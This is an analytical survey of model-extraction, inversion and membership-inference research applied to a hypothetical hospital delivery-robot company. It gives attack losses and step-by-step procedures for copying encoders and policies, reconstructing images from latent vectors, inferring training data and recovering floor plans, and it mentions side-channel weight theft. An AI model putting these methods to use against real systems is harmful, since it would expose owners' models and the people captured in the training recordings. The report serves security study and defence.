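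## Can an encoder be copied, or its outputs turned back into sensor data?

A partner that receives only predicted frames from Parcelwright's simulator has to build its own encoder. If the interface also returns latent states, the partner can copy Parcelwright's encoder directly, as several research groups have done with image encoders. Researchers have also rebuilt camera images from an encoder's output and tested whether that output reveals which images were in the training data. Most of these experiments used encoders for single images, not parts of a world model.

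### Why vectors give away more than labels

A classifier with 1,000 classes returns one label per image, which carries at most about 10 bits. A ResNet-50, a common image network, returns 2,048 numbers when it serves as an encoder. These numbers are partly redundant, so they carry less extra information than the count suggests, but each one is another target that the copy can be trained to match. The attacker can also compare vectors to see how the encoder places each image relative to every other image they have sent, whereas a label shows only the image's class.

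Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, compared two ways to copy an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made one copy from the encoder's output vectors and another from the labels of a classifier built on top of the encoder. To score each copy, they froze it and trained a one-layer classifier on its output. The copy made from vectors reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10, and the copy made from labels reached 66.9%. On photographs of house numbers, they reached 69.6% and 38.1%, respectively.

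Vectors help an attacker most when the query images are unlike the encoder's training data. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, measured how often classifiers built on the copy and on the original gave the same label. When the attacker queried a CIFAR10 encoder with CIFAR10 images, agreement was 0.785 using vectors and 0.712 using labels. With images of house numbers, it was 0.507 using vectors and 0.192 using labels. A CIFAR10 classifier must assign every house number to one of ten classes, such as frog or truck, so its labels help little in training the copy, while the vectors for two house numbers still differ in informative ways. An outsider with no recordings of hospital corridors would be in much the same position as the attacker using house numbers.

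### Three attacks from 2022

Most early targets were encoders trained with contrastive learning. This method trains an encoder on unlabelled images to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one image (flipped or recoloured, say) and dissimilar vectors to different images.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, trained a copy to match the original's vectors. Let $E$ be the original encoder, $\hat{E}$ the copy, $D$ the attacker's set of images and $\tilde{x}$ an altered version of image $x$. The copy minimises

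$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\,\|E(x) - \hat{E}(x)\| + \lambda\,\|E(x) - \hat{E}(\tilde{x})\|\,\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 20$. The term with $\tilde{x}$ trains the copy to give the altered image the vector that the original gave the unaltered one. Without it, the copy's accuracy at recognising traffic signs fell from 79.2% to 51.5%.

The same term also reduces the number of queries needed. A contrastive encoder gives an image and its altered version nearly the same vector, so the attacker can query 2,500 original images once and reuse those outputs throughout training. Also querying a freshly altered version of every image in each of 100 training rounds would bring the total to 252,500 queries. Liu and colleagues tried both methods, and the copies were equally accurate.

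The attack by Sha and colleagues, Cont-Steal, compares images with each other as well. For image $i$ in a batch, with $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}'_i$ as two altered versions of it, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(\hat{E}(\tilde{x}_i),\,E(\tilde{x}'_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(\hat{E}(\tilde{x}_i),\,E(\tilde{x}'_k))/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(\hat{E}(\tilde{x}_i),\,\hat{E}(\tilde{x}_k))/\tau}}$$

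"Sim" is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near vectors from far ones. The loss is small when the copy's vector for an image is close to the original's vector for the same image and far from the vectors for all other images. In one test, Cont-Steal reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for plain matching of vectors.

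Dziedzic and colleagues compared several losses for training a copy of an encoder and found that the choice greatly affected the copy's accuracy. They sent 200,000 queries to an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. On a 100-class task, the copy trained with a contrastive loss reached 53.4% accuracy, while the one trained with squared error reached 22.6%.

The table compares how well the copies and the originals did on downstream tasks. CLIP is OpenAI's encoder for matching images with text, and Clarifai sells access to an encoder.

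| Attack by | Encoder copied | Queries | Later task | Original | Copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Trained on CIFAR10 | 2,500 | Traffic signs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Clarifai's | 5,000 | Traffic signs | 61.0% | 58.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP | 113,000 | Traffic signs | 80.5% | 74.5% |
| Sha and colleagues | Trained on CIFAR10 | About 10,000 | Ten types of object | 73.4% | 72.9% |
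| Dziedzic and colleagues | Trained on CIFAR10 | 9,000 | CIFAR10 | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | Trained on ImageNet | 250,000 | 100-class photographs | 71.5% | 57.0% |

The queries used to copy Clarifai's encoder cost $16, while using the paid service to train and test four classifiers cost $931.60. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs, and copying it took 113,000 images and 54 hours on one graphics card.

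These scores make the copies look closer to the originals than they are. Liu and colleagues also trained an encoder on the attacker's 2,500 images without querying anything, and it reached 71.4% on traffic signs, so the theft added only about eight points. On house numbers, their copy of the CIFAR10 encoder scored 77.0% and the original 59.6%, so the two clearly don't produce the same vectors. The difference would matter to someone who wants to plug the copy into Parcelwright's other components, though hardly to someone who only wants a good image encoder.

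More recent work has mostly refined these attacks or pursued narrower goals. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to undo the noise or rounding that some providers apply to vectors, which made copies up to 24.63 percentage points more accurate. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes how to work out the way a vision-language model divides its input images, which helps an attacker design images that fool the model but doesn't produce a working copy. The B4B defence detects attackers by their queries, which tend to cover much more of the latent space than a customer's do.

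### When the copy uses different coordinates

The coordinates of a latent state are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every latent state in a world model by an invertible matrix $R$ leaves every predicted frame the same if the dynamics model and decoder first multiply their latent inputs by $R^{-1}$ and the dynamics model multiplies its prediction by $R$. Contrastive training doesn't fully determine the coordinates either, because rotating all the vectors together preserves the angles between them. Two encoders trained separately on the same corridors would therefore be unlikely to produce the same latent values for the same input.

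An attacker who trains a copy to match the original's vectors directly, as Liu and colleagues did, gets vectors in the original's coordinates and doesn't need to convert them. A loss that compares only the angles between the copied vectors and the originals doesn't constrain the copied vectors' lengths. In their tests, switching to such a loss cut accuracy on traffic signs from 79.4% to 61.1%.

Conversion is necessary when the attacker wants to attach a separately trained encoder to the victim's dynamics model. Suppose a rival copies the dynamics model from a stolen Parcelwright robot but can't get the encoder, which runs on a locked chip. The rival has an encoder trained on its own fleet, and the robot's logs hold some camera images with the latent states Parcelwright's encoder produced for them.

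Let $z$ be Parcelwright's vector for an image and $\hat{z}$ the rival's, both with $d$ numbers, and suppose that $z = M\hat{z}$ for one unknown $d \times d$ matrix $M$. As with the noiseless linear model, $d$ independent pairs are just enough to recover the matrix. With the rival's vectors for $d$ logged images as the columns of $\hat{Z}$ and Parcelwright's as the columns of $Z$,

$$M = Z\hat{Z}^{-1}$$

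No other matrix fits, because every possible $\hat{z}$ is a linear combination of those $d$ vectors. Their images under $M$ therefore determine the image of $\hat{z}$. If the two systems also differ by a constant shift, the rival needs $d+1$ pairs, chosen so that the differences between the rival's vectors span all $d$ dimensions.

Take $d = 2$. For one image, the rival's encoder gives $(1, 0)$ and Parcelwright's gives $(0, 1)$. For another, they give $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Subtracting one pair from the other shows that $(0, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 0)$, so

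$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is a quarter turn. A third image with the rival's vector $(2, 3)$ should then have Parcelwright's vector $(-3, 2)$.

The third image matters because two independent pairs in two dimensions always fit some matrix perfectly, even if the encoders are not linearly related. A real attacker would collect many more than $d$ pairs, find the matrix with the smallest total squared error, and check it on pairs left out of the fit. For 512 dimensions, the minimum is 512 pairs, or about 102 seconds of a robot's log at five steps a second. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so their vectors are nearly linearly dependent, and small errors in them would cause large errors in $M$. Images from many different places would work better.

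Any remaining error becomes an error in a rollout's starting state, which the stolen dynamics model can then amplify at every step, just as it can amplify a copy's one-step errors.

### Turning latent states back into images

An attacker can also train a network to run the encoder backwards, which researchers call inversion. The attacker sends many images $x$ to the encoder, keeps each vector $E(x)$, and trains an inverter $G$ to minimise the average of

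$$\|G(E(x)) - x\|$$

After that, $G$ can estimate the image behind a vector even if the attacker has never had that image. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights, but does need images similar to the ones they hope to recover. $G$ can't restore anything the encoder discarded, so it fills the gaps with whatever was typical in its own training data. A reconstruction may therefore show a convincing face that doesn't match anyone who was in the corridor.

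Inversion is useful to an attacker when someone else's latent states leak, for example if Parcelwright's robots upload vectors instead of video and the company treats the vectors as anonymous. A partner gains nothing by inverting vectors for images it sent itself. An attacker may not need to train an inversion model, because a suitable decoder may already exist. DreamerV3 comes with a decoder that reconstructs images from latent states, and comma.ai's encoder came from Stable Diffusion, which has a matching public decoder.

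Cars that share what they sense offer a realistic test. Each car sends its neighbours a map of features seen from above instead of raw video, and some driving world models use the same kind of layout for their latent state. In *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter on such maps from OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset, and tested how well it rebuilt each car's front camera image. The maps came from a perception model that labels roads and vehicles, not from a world model.

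The reconstructions were poor by the usual measures. Their structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.352, where 1 means identical. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio was 13.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 21% of the full brightness range. But Wang and colleagues report that the type and colour of vehicles could still be recovered, which might be enough to follow a particular car.

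Neither score is a good measure of how recognisable an image is, because both average over the whole image. Wang and colleagues then added a network that hides visual detail before the car sends its map. They describe the new reconstructions as significantly degraded, but structural similarity fell only to 0.347 and the signal-to-noise ratio to 12.9 decibels. For Parcelwright, a more useful test would be whether a stranger can read the name on a ward door in the reconstruction, because the door sign might take up 1% of the image and barely affect either score.

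### Finding training images through the encoder

Membership inference on an encoder has to work without labels or confidence scores. *EncoderMI* (2021) introduced an attack that exploits contrastive training itself. An encoder that has overfitted gives altered versions of a training image more similar vectors than it gives altered versions of a new image. The attack goes as follows:

1. Make $n$ altered versions of the image and get a vector for each.
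2. Compute the similarity of every pair of vectors, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ scores.
3. Train a shadow encoder on known data and use its scores to learn what members look like.
4. Apply that rule to the scores from the target encoder.

The simplest version of the rule averages the scores and calls the image a member if the average exceeds a threshold.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, tested this attack on three generations of MoCo, a contrastive method. They trained each encoder on 20,000 small images and told the attacker which of 4,000 sample images were members, so the attacker didn't need a shadow encoder. With ten altered versions per image and a ResNet-18 as the encoder, the attack's accuracy was 50.0% on the first generation (equivalent to guessing), 59.2% on the second and 74.7% on the third. A simpler attack, which fed the image's vector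 straight into a classifier, did slightly better on the third generation, at 75.5%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that encoders with better features leak more, but their results support this only in part. Between the second and third generations, the ResNet-18's feature quality stayed flat (52.3% and 52.1% on their test) while the attack's accuracy rose by more than 15 points, so something else in the newer training method must explain the rise. *Captured by Captions* (2025), which measures memorisation in CLIP from its output vectors, reports no trade-off between memorisation and performance.

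An accuracy of 75% also overstates how useful the attack is. Sun and colleagues report that the *EncoderMI* attack caught 29.1% of members on the third generation. They label this the rate at 0.1% false positives, but the attack that was purely guessing scored 10.0% in the same column, so the real false-positive rate is almost certainly 10%. In the earlier example of the hospital's 10,000 archived trips, an attack with these rates would correctly flag 29 trips and wrongly flag 990. The encoders were also trained for 2,000 passes over their images, probably far more than any company would make over a fleet's video.

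*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) comes closer to proprietary sensor data. It tests whether attacks on four encoders of heart recordings can determine if a person, rather than a single recording, was in the training data. For Parcelwright, the equivalent of a person would be a whole building. In some tests, nearly everyone in a dataset was in the training data, so the non-members came from other datasets instead of the same population. This could inflate the attack's success.

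### The déjà vu test

An encoder given only part of a training image might also reveal what was in the rest. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues tested this in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) by splitting ImageNet into three parts. They trained one encoder on part A and another, in the same way, on part B, and kept the third part as a public reference collection.

From each test image in part A, the researchers cut out a piece of background without the main object. They gave this piece to encoder A, found the public images with the most similar vectors, and took a vote of their labels to guess the object. They repeated this with encoder B, which had never trained on that image. Encoder B also beats the one-in-1,000 odds of random guessing, because the background can hint at the object, as water does for a waterbird. Memorisation is therefore measured by how many more guesses are correct with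 A than with B. If 50 guesses in 100 were correct with A and 30 with B, memorisation would account for 20.

Meehan and colleagues found such memorisation in several training methods, even with half of ImageNet as training data. In one case, a patch of plain water from a training image was enough to reconstruct a black swan, whereas water from an unseen image produced only some kind of waterbird. More rounds of training made the memorisation worse, and standard tests of an encoder's quality didn't reveal it.

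The test needs the exact pixels of part of a training image, which Meehan and colleagues acknowledge an attacker would rarely have. The hospital's own cameras would not supply them, because they film the corridors from the ceiling and not from a robot's height. But if someone obtained the half of a Parcelwright frame that shows only a wall and a bed rail, an encoder with this flaw could help them work out who or what was in the other half.

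### Encoders trained with a dynamics model

None of these experiments used an encoder trained jointly with a dynamics model, so their success rates may not apply to that kind of encoder.

Inversion probably carries over best, since DreamerV3's reconstruction term favours latent states that keep the image's detail. But an attacker who intercepts only the latent state $z_t$ may miss details that the model stores in the recurrent summary $h_t$. A JEPA-style encoder has no reconstruction term, so how much an inverter could recover would depend on what the encoder learns to discard.

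An attacker can copy an encoder by matching its vectors, however the encoder was trained. But Liu and colleagues kept their query count at 2,500 by reusing each image's vector for altered versions of that image, and whether this works depends on the training. A contrastive encoder gives a corridor and its mirror image nearly the same vector, while DreamerV3's encoder has to give them different vectors so that the decoder can put the door on the correct side. The attacker would have to query every altered image separately or do without them. The hidden state and random sampling would also make querying harder, as they do for someone copying a dynamics model.

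The *EncoderMI* attack has the same weakness, since it relies on how similar the encoder's outputs are for altered versions of the same input. Reconstruction error is a more natural signal for an encoder trained to rebuild its input, and the ECG audit used it for two of its four encoders. The audit hid random parts of each recording and measured how well the model filled them in.

The déjà vu comparison would need the least change. Parcelwright could train two world models on different sets of buildings, hide part of a frame from one set, and check whether the model trained on that set fills in the missing part better than the other. An outsider would struggle to run this test because it requires a second full-sized model trained on comparable recordings.

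## Can a policy be copied by watching it act?

A robot's movements reveal its policy's actions. An attacker who records enough situations and actions can train another policy to act the same way, without access to the encoder or the world model. Researchers have tested this mostly on small simulated tasks, where the attacker gets exactly the same inputs as the policy.

### Extraction as imitation learning

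Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations by an expert, originally a person. If the expert is a company's policy and the learner has no permission to copy it, the same procedure is an extraction attack. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the attacker records many states and the action the target policy chose in each, then trains a copy to choose the same actions. The same method copies a dynamics model, with predicted states in place of actions.

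A technician with a Parcelwright robot on a bench could copy its policy by showing it images and recording the wheel commands. As with a copied dynamics model, errors can compound, because a small mistake can take the copy to a state for which it has no examples. Many imitation methods therefore also let the copy practise in the environment.

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) gave an early demonstration of policy copying on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task. Its three target policies came from different reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a policy by trial and error to collect reward. The attacker recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each target, including the rewards, and pretrained a copy on them. The attacker then continued training the copy by trial and error in a replica of the environment.

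Behzadan and Hsu used the copies to attack the original policies. With the copies, they crafted adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network choose a different action, and many of these also worked on the originals. For one target, an average of 175 examples per 500-step episode worked on the original when the copy was made with 5,000 recorded steps. The average fell to 78 with 2,500 steps and about three with 1,000.

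They also used the copies to train an attacker that decides when to interfere with the target's observations. It needed only about six to eleven interventions per episode to reduce each target's reward by at least 477 points, in a task that gives one point per step. This test assumed that every intervention made the target take the action the attacker wanted. The copies hadn't trained long enough to master Cartpole, so a copy that performs too poorly to be useful to a competitor may still help someone crash a robot.

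### The attack by Chen and colleagues

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, wanted copies that also perform as well as the original. They define a successful attack by two limits, $\delta$ on the difference in reward and $\xi$ on the difference in actions. For every sequence of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$, with $a_i^*$ as the target's action in state $s_i$ and $a_i$ as the copy's, a $(\delta, \xi)$-extraction attack must satisfy

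$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i^*)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i)\Big]\Big| \le \delta$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,d(\{a_1^*, \dots, a_T^*\},\, \{a_1, \dots, a_T\})\,\big] \le \xi$$

The limit on reward measures accuracy, and the limit on actions measures fidelity.

Their theorem says that a good enough imitation learner provides such an attack. Suppose the learner guarantees that the copy's actions are, on average, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target's. The theorem then has three conditions:

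- The learner searches the same class of policies as the one the target belongs to.
- The most reward available on the steps where the two policies differ is less than $\delta$.
- $\xi \le \epsilon$.

The last condition is reversed, because a distance of at most $\epsilon$ guarantees a distance of at most $\xi$ only if $\epsilon \le \xi$. Chen and colleagues set the two equal in their experiments, so the error makes no difference there.

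Suppose a copy differs from the target on three steps out of 200, and no step is worth more than one point. By the theorem's reasoning, their rewards differ by at most three points. But this reasoning compares the two policies on the same sequence of states. In Cartpole, one wrong push can topple the pole and lose every later point, and the theorem's bound doesn't include that loss. The theorem makes the analogy between extraction and imitation precise, but it is of little use for predicting how well a copy will do once it runs on its own.

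The attacker in the paper doesn't know which algorithm trained the target. Chen and colleagues take the first condition to mean that the copy should use the same algorithm, so their attack begins by guessing it:

1. Train shadow policies in the target's environment with five common algorithms, and keep those that perform well.
2. Record the shadow policies' actions and train a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from a sequence of actions.
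3. Run the target in the environment and apply this classifier to its actions.
4. Train a copy with the identified algorithm by generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's, while the copy learns to make that harder.
5. Repeat the fourth step until a copy earns as much reward as the target.

They tested the classifier on Cartpole and the Atari game Pong, with 50 shadow policies per algorithm and 50 action sequences from each policy. On Cartpole its average accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. They split the sequences at random, so the training and test sets probably contained sequences from the same policies. In a harder test, on policies with different training settings or an extra layer, accuracy was between 71.6% and 80%. The classifier can't identify the target's algorithm if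 it isn't one of the five.

Chen and colleagues tested the copies only on Cartpole. A performance score of 100% in the paper means that a copy matched the target's reward. In the run they illustrate, the first attempt failed and the second succeeded. Copies trained with the wrong algorithm rarely earned high rewards.

The 97% figure for behaviour is easy to misread as the share of identical actions. For each state, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 actions from each policy and compared the two distributions, $p$ and $q$, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the paper defines as

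$$d_{JS}(p, q) = \mathrm{KL}[\,p \,\|\, m\,] + \mathrm{KL}[\,q \,\|\, m\,], \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

When the target policy was trained with the PPO algorithm, the copy's divergence from it was below 0.05 in 97% of states. That threshold is fairly loose, because the paper's formula also gives a divergence below 0.05 between a policy that pushes left half the time and one that pushes left 71% of the time. But policies that Chen and colleagues trained independently with the same algorithm differed from the target far more, so the copy had learned the target's particular behavior as well as the task.

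The attack makes little sense as a way to steal competence, because the attacker has to train dozens of policies that already do the task well in order to build the classifier. A rival who could do that for hospital deliveries would need Parcelwright's policy only to learn how Parcelwright's robots in particular behave.

*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) removed the need for the environment. The attacker can only send inputs to the policy and read its actions, and doesn't know the range of valid inputs. This kind of attack could be slow on a physical robot. If it took 5 million queries, a robot on a bench that answered five a second would need about twelve days. Realistic inputs would also be much harder to guess for Parcelwright's camera images than for a short list of joint angles.

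Chen and colleagues tried two uses for their method. On Pong, they made 1,000 adversarial examples on each substitute policy and tested them on the targets. The examples worked more often when the substitute came from the same family of algorithms as the target, and the classifier helps the attacker choose that family. On Cartpole, they tested whether a copy keeps the owner's watermark, a hidden pattern of behaviour that lets the owner recognise a stolen policy.

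The watermark was a fixed sequence of actions in five states that never occur in normal Cartpole. The owner trained the policy to perform the sequence and could later test a suspect policy by putting it in those states. In the normal task, the copies did as well as the watermarked originals for all three algorithms tested, but they behaved quite differently in the owner's test. The demonstrations never included the five states, so the copies did not pick up the watermark and the attacker didn't need to find or remove it.

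### Behaviour off the usual path

In the same way, a copy can lack anything else that the policy does only in rare situations. If Parcelwright's robots meet a flooded corridor once in 1,000 trips, someone who records 500 trips has about a 61% chance of never seeing one. An observer can easily stage some situations, such as a box in a robot's way, but a flood in a hospital is harder to arrange.

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) warn in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* that outside observers could clone the policies of deployed robots without the owners' consent. But a person filming a robot in a lobby has much poorer data than the attackers in these experiments. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker observes the states and the corresponding actions, while the person filming sees the robot turn but has to guess what its lidar registered and which destination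 it had been given.

In *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023) study an attacker who can't choose which states it observes. The attacker wants a copy of the policy whose action is within a chosen distance $\psi$ of the original's in every state. It tries to make up for the missing observations with approximate knowledge of the system's dynamics and of the reward that the owner trained the policy to maximise.

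The attacker first lists candidate copies of the policy, before seeing it act. Training by gradient ascent adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and should stop near a point where the gradient is zero. To find candidates, the attacker estimates the gradient across the space of possible parameters and uses a solver to list the points where it could be zero. The attacker then watches the real policy and discards every candidate whose action differs from the observed one by more than $\psi$.

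Sajid and colleagues tested this on two standard control tasks: an inverted pendulum and a car that must climb out of a valley. In both, the attacker observed 150 state–action pairs, and the researchers repeated the elimination 25 times from different starting conditions.

| Task | Allowed error $\psi$ | Candidates at the start | Left after 150 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.04 | 2,047 | 1 to 13, average 4.24 |
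| Car in a valley | 0.55 | 9,136 | 2 to 23, average 6.13 |

In one run with the car, three candidates remained. All three stayed within the allowed error along the observed path, but one exceeded it when Sajid and colleagues sampled states from the whole state space. An attacker with only the 150 observations could not have told which one was wrong.

They prove that at least one surviving candidate is within $\psi$ of the original everywhere, though not which one. The proof rests on several assumptions:

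- The target's parameters are at a point where the gradient of $J$ is exactly zero.
- The attacker knows the network's architecture and a bounded region that contains its parameters.
- The attacker's version of $J$ is wrong by no more than a known amount.
- Rewards are bounded, and the policy's actions change smoothly with its parameters.

Real training often stops before the gradient reaches zero, and a company's reward function is usually secret. Sajid and colleagues also estimated some of the constants in the proof from data, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their own experiments. Policy size is a bigger obstacle because the attack samples the parameter space on a grid. Ten values per parameter would give $10^{11}$ grid points for the pendulum policy's 11 parameters and $10^{1000}$ for a thousand parameters. Policies that process camera images commonly have millions.

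### What a copied policy reveals about the world model

Even a perfect copy of a policy doesn't include the world model that the original trained in. A Parcelwright robot can't climb stairs, so it waits for the lift whether its world model predicts a wait of 20 seconds or 60. An observer therefore can't infer the prediction from the robot's behaviour.

A policy that accepts many different goals can reveal far more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can query such a policy can estimate how its environment responds to actions. Suppose an attacker wants to know the probability $P$ that lift doors open when the robot presses the button. The attacker asks the robot either to turn left now and then have the doors open on at most $k$ of the next 20 presses, or to turn right now and then have them open on more than $k$. A competent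 robot turns in the direction paired with the likelier outcome. The attacker repeats the request with larger values of $k$. If the robot switches from right to left when $k$ reaches 8, the attacker can estimate $P$ at about 8/20, or 0.4.

The accuracy of the estimate $\hat{P}$ depends on how competent the policy is. Let $n$ be the longest chain of sub-goals that it can handle, and suppose that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance (this $\delta$ is unrelated to the one in Chen and colleagues' definition). Then

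$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with $P = 0.5$ and a policy with $\delta = 0$, the error is at most 0.1 when $n = 51$ and at most 0.05 when $n = 201$. Richens and colleagues also prove that a policy gives no useful limits on these probabilities if it is optimal only for goals that depend on the next state.

The theorem covers deterministic policies in fully observed environments with finitely many states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to stochastic policies and partially observed environments, although stochastic policies yield less accurate estimates.

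The result applies to the environment in which the policy is competent. If a policy was trained inside a world model and is close to optimal there, the same argument would recover the world model's predictions, including the false prediction that clean glass doors are open. This would be difficult in practice because a delivery robot accepts destinations, not the choices that would reveal predictions about lift doors. A copy made by watching deliveries can only learn to carry out the kinds of request that customers made. Working out the layout of a policy's training environment is a related attack with its own evidence.

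### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model would be a more promising target for this kind of querying because it takes written instructions. But as of late 2026, no published attack seems to have copied one this way. Gong and colleagues reviewed 96 papers and sorted the security risks to the models themselves into four categories, none of which is extraction. There is also little research on extracting older kinds of policy. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes extraction attacks on them as limited compared with those on supervised models.

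The closest experiment comes from a test of a watermark. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, worked with π0.5, which is a VLA model, and LingBot-VA, which predicts how the scene will change and then infers the action that would produce that change. Both start from random noise $z$ and turn it into a short sequence of actions. To mark a model, the owner sometimes replaces $z$ with

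$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta r$$

where $r$ is noise generated from a secret key and $\beta$ sets the strength of the mark. The mixture has the same distribution as ordinary noise, so the actions look normal to anyone without the key. From recordings of 16 runs, the owner's test identified all the marked services at a false-positive rate of 1%.

That test assumes the thief is still running the owner's service and reselling its output. Liu and colleagues also trained student policies on the marked models' actions by behaviour cloning. The students drew their own noise, and the test's accuracy in identifying them fell close to chance, with an AUC of 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA. The mark disappeared because the marked actions in the demonstrations had no visible pattern for a student to learn, whereas in Cartpole the demonstrations left out the marked states.

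The students partly learned a more obvious mark, and the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.87. In that version, the robot's current state determined a small bias in the noise, which produced a repeatable pattern in the actions. But the noise no longer exactly matched ordinary noise, and the owner no longer had a large supply of possible keys.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes another approach, aimed at people who adapt a protected model and claim the result as their own. The owner plants a hidden response in the model and later checks for it through a few of the suspect model's interfaces. According to Liu and colleagues, behaviour cloning on ordinary tasks can also weaken such marks.

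The student models in the watermark experiment were trained by behaviour cloning, which uses only the actions that LingBot-VA outputs. LingBot-VA also predicts future scenes internally, but cloning doesn't directly copy the part that makes those predictions, so a thief gets little of the model behind the actions.

### Taking the model from the device

Someone who steals a robot may be able to copy its weight files and skip imitation. Even when the files are out of reach, the processor's power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions can depend on the network it is running. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, measured the electromagnetic emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a type of small computer used in robots, and could easily tell which of 15 well-known image networks it was running. They recovered the architecture but not the weights,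 and the computer was not part of a working robot or vehicle. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that graphics processors in small devices can leak weights too, and *Kraken* (2026) studies electromagnetic attacks both close to the chip and from farther away.

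## What can be recovered about the places and scenes in the training data?

A copied policy may reveal something about the buildings where the original was trained. The best action at a given spot depends on where the walls and the destination are, so a long list of best actions narrows down the building's possible layouts. Researchers have recovered small simulated floor plans this way. A world model could reveal more because it can generate images of the scenes it predicts, but most of the evidence for that comes from video generators unrelated to robotics.

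### A floor plan from a policy's actions

In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a grid world, a simulated floor of square cells that are either free or blocked. When they removed every obstacle, the agent still took its old route to the goal. It had memorised the way through one map, so its actions carried information about the missing obstacles.

Their attacker can send observations to the policy and read its actions, but can't see its weights. To study the worst case, Pan and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the possible states and actions, the starting positions and the reward function. The attacker lacks only the transition dynamics, the rule for where each action leads from each cell, which in a grid world comes down to the floor plan. To test a candidate floor plan $T$, the attacker trains a new policy $\pi^*_T$ on it and compares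 that policy with the target:

$$\text{Score}(T) = \sum_{s} \Delta\big(\pi_{\text{target}}(s),\, \pi^*_T(s)\big)$$

If the target always picks a single action, $\Delta$ is 1 in states where the two policies pick the same action and 0 elsewhere. If the target gives a probability for each action, $\Delta$ is 1 where the two policies' probabilities are within a distance of 0.02 of each other. A map on which the policies agree in 28 of 30 states scores 28.

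Nobody could score every map. A 7 by 7 grid with a known goal has 48 unknown cells, which allows $2^{48}$ arrangements, or about 280 trillion. Pan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of guesses by recombining the best ones:

1. Generate random maps that obey a few rules about floor plans.
2. Score each map and keep the best ones unchanged.
3. Make new maps by splicing pairs of high-scoring ones and flipping each cell with a probability of 5%. Discard any that break the rules.
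4. Return to step 2 until the search reaches its limit.

Under the rules, all free cells connect, there is exactly one goal, and walls are one cell thick. The attacker also knows where the outer walls are. Pan and colleagues tested the attack on 20 random floor plans, with policies that received only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, like a very crude lidar. The table gives the share of cells that each search correctly marked as free or blocked.

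| Search method | Target gives one action | Target gives probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 61.31% | 68.55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

The genetic algorithm gets about two of the 49 cells wrong in its best result and about five in its other result. Random search shows how much of this accuracy an attacker can get with almost no effort. Probabilities help because they show how close the policy came to choosing a different action.

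Pan and colleagues ran eight searches per map and describe the figures as the best recovery rates, so a typical search may do worse. On one map they follow in detail, the average candidate in searches against the single-action policy had only about 70% of its cells correct.

The attack would be much harder on Parcelwright's policy. Each target in the experiment trained on one map with one fixed goal until it stopped improving, while Parcelwright's policy trains on dozens of buildings and accepts new destinations. The search also has to train a policy for every map it scores. That took a little over an hour in total for a 7 by 7 grid, but a hospital floor might need 10,000 cells.

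### Picking the training environment from a list

An attacker with a shortlist has an easier task. Suppose someone suspects that Parcelwright trained a policy in one of six buildings and can simulate all six. Pan and colleagues' other attack would then work as follows, with $N$ as the number of candidates:

1. Train several shadow policies in each candidate environment.
2. Run every shadow policy in all $N$ environments and record the mean and variance of its reward in each, which gives $2N$ numbers per policy.
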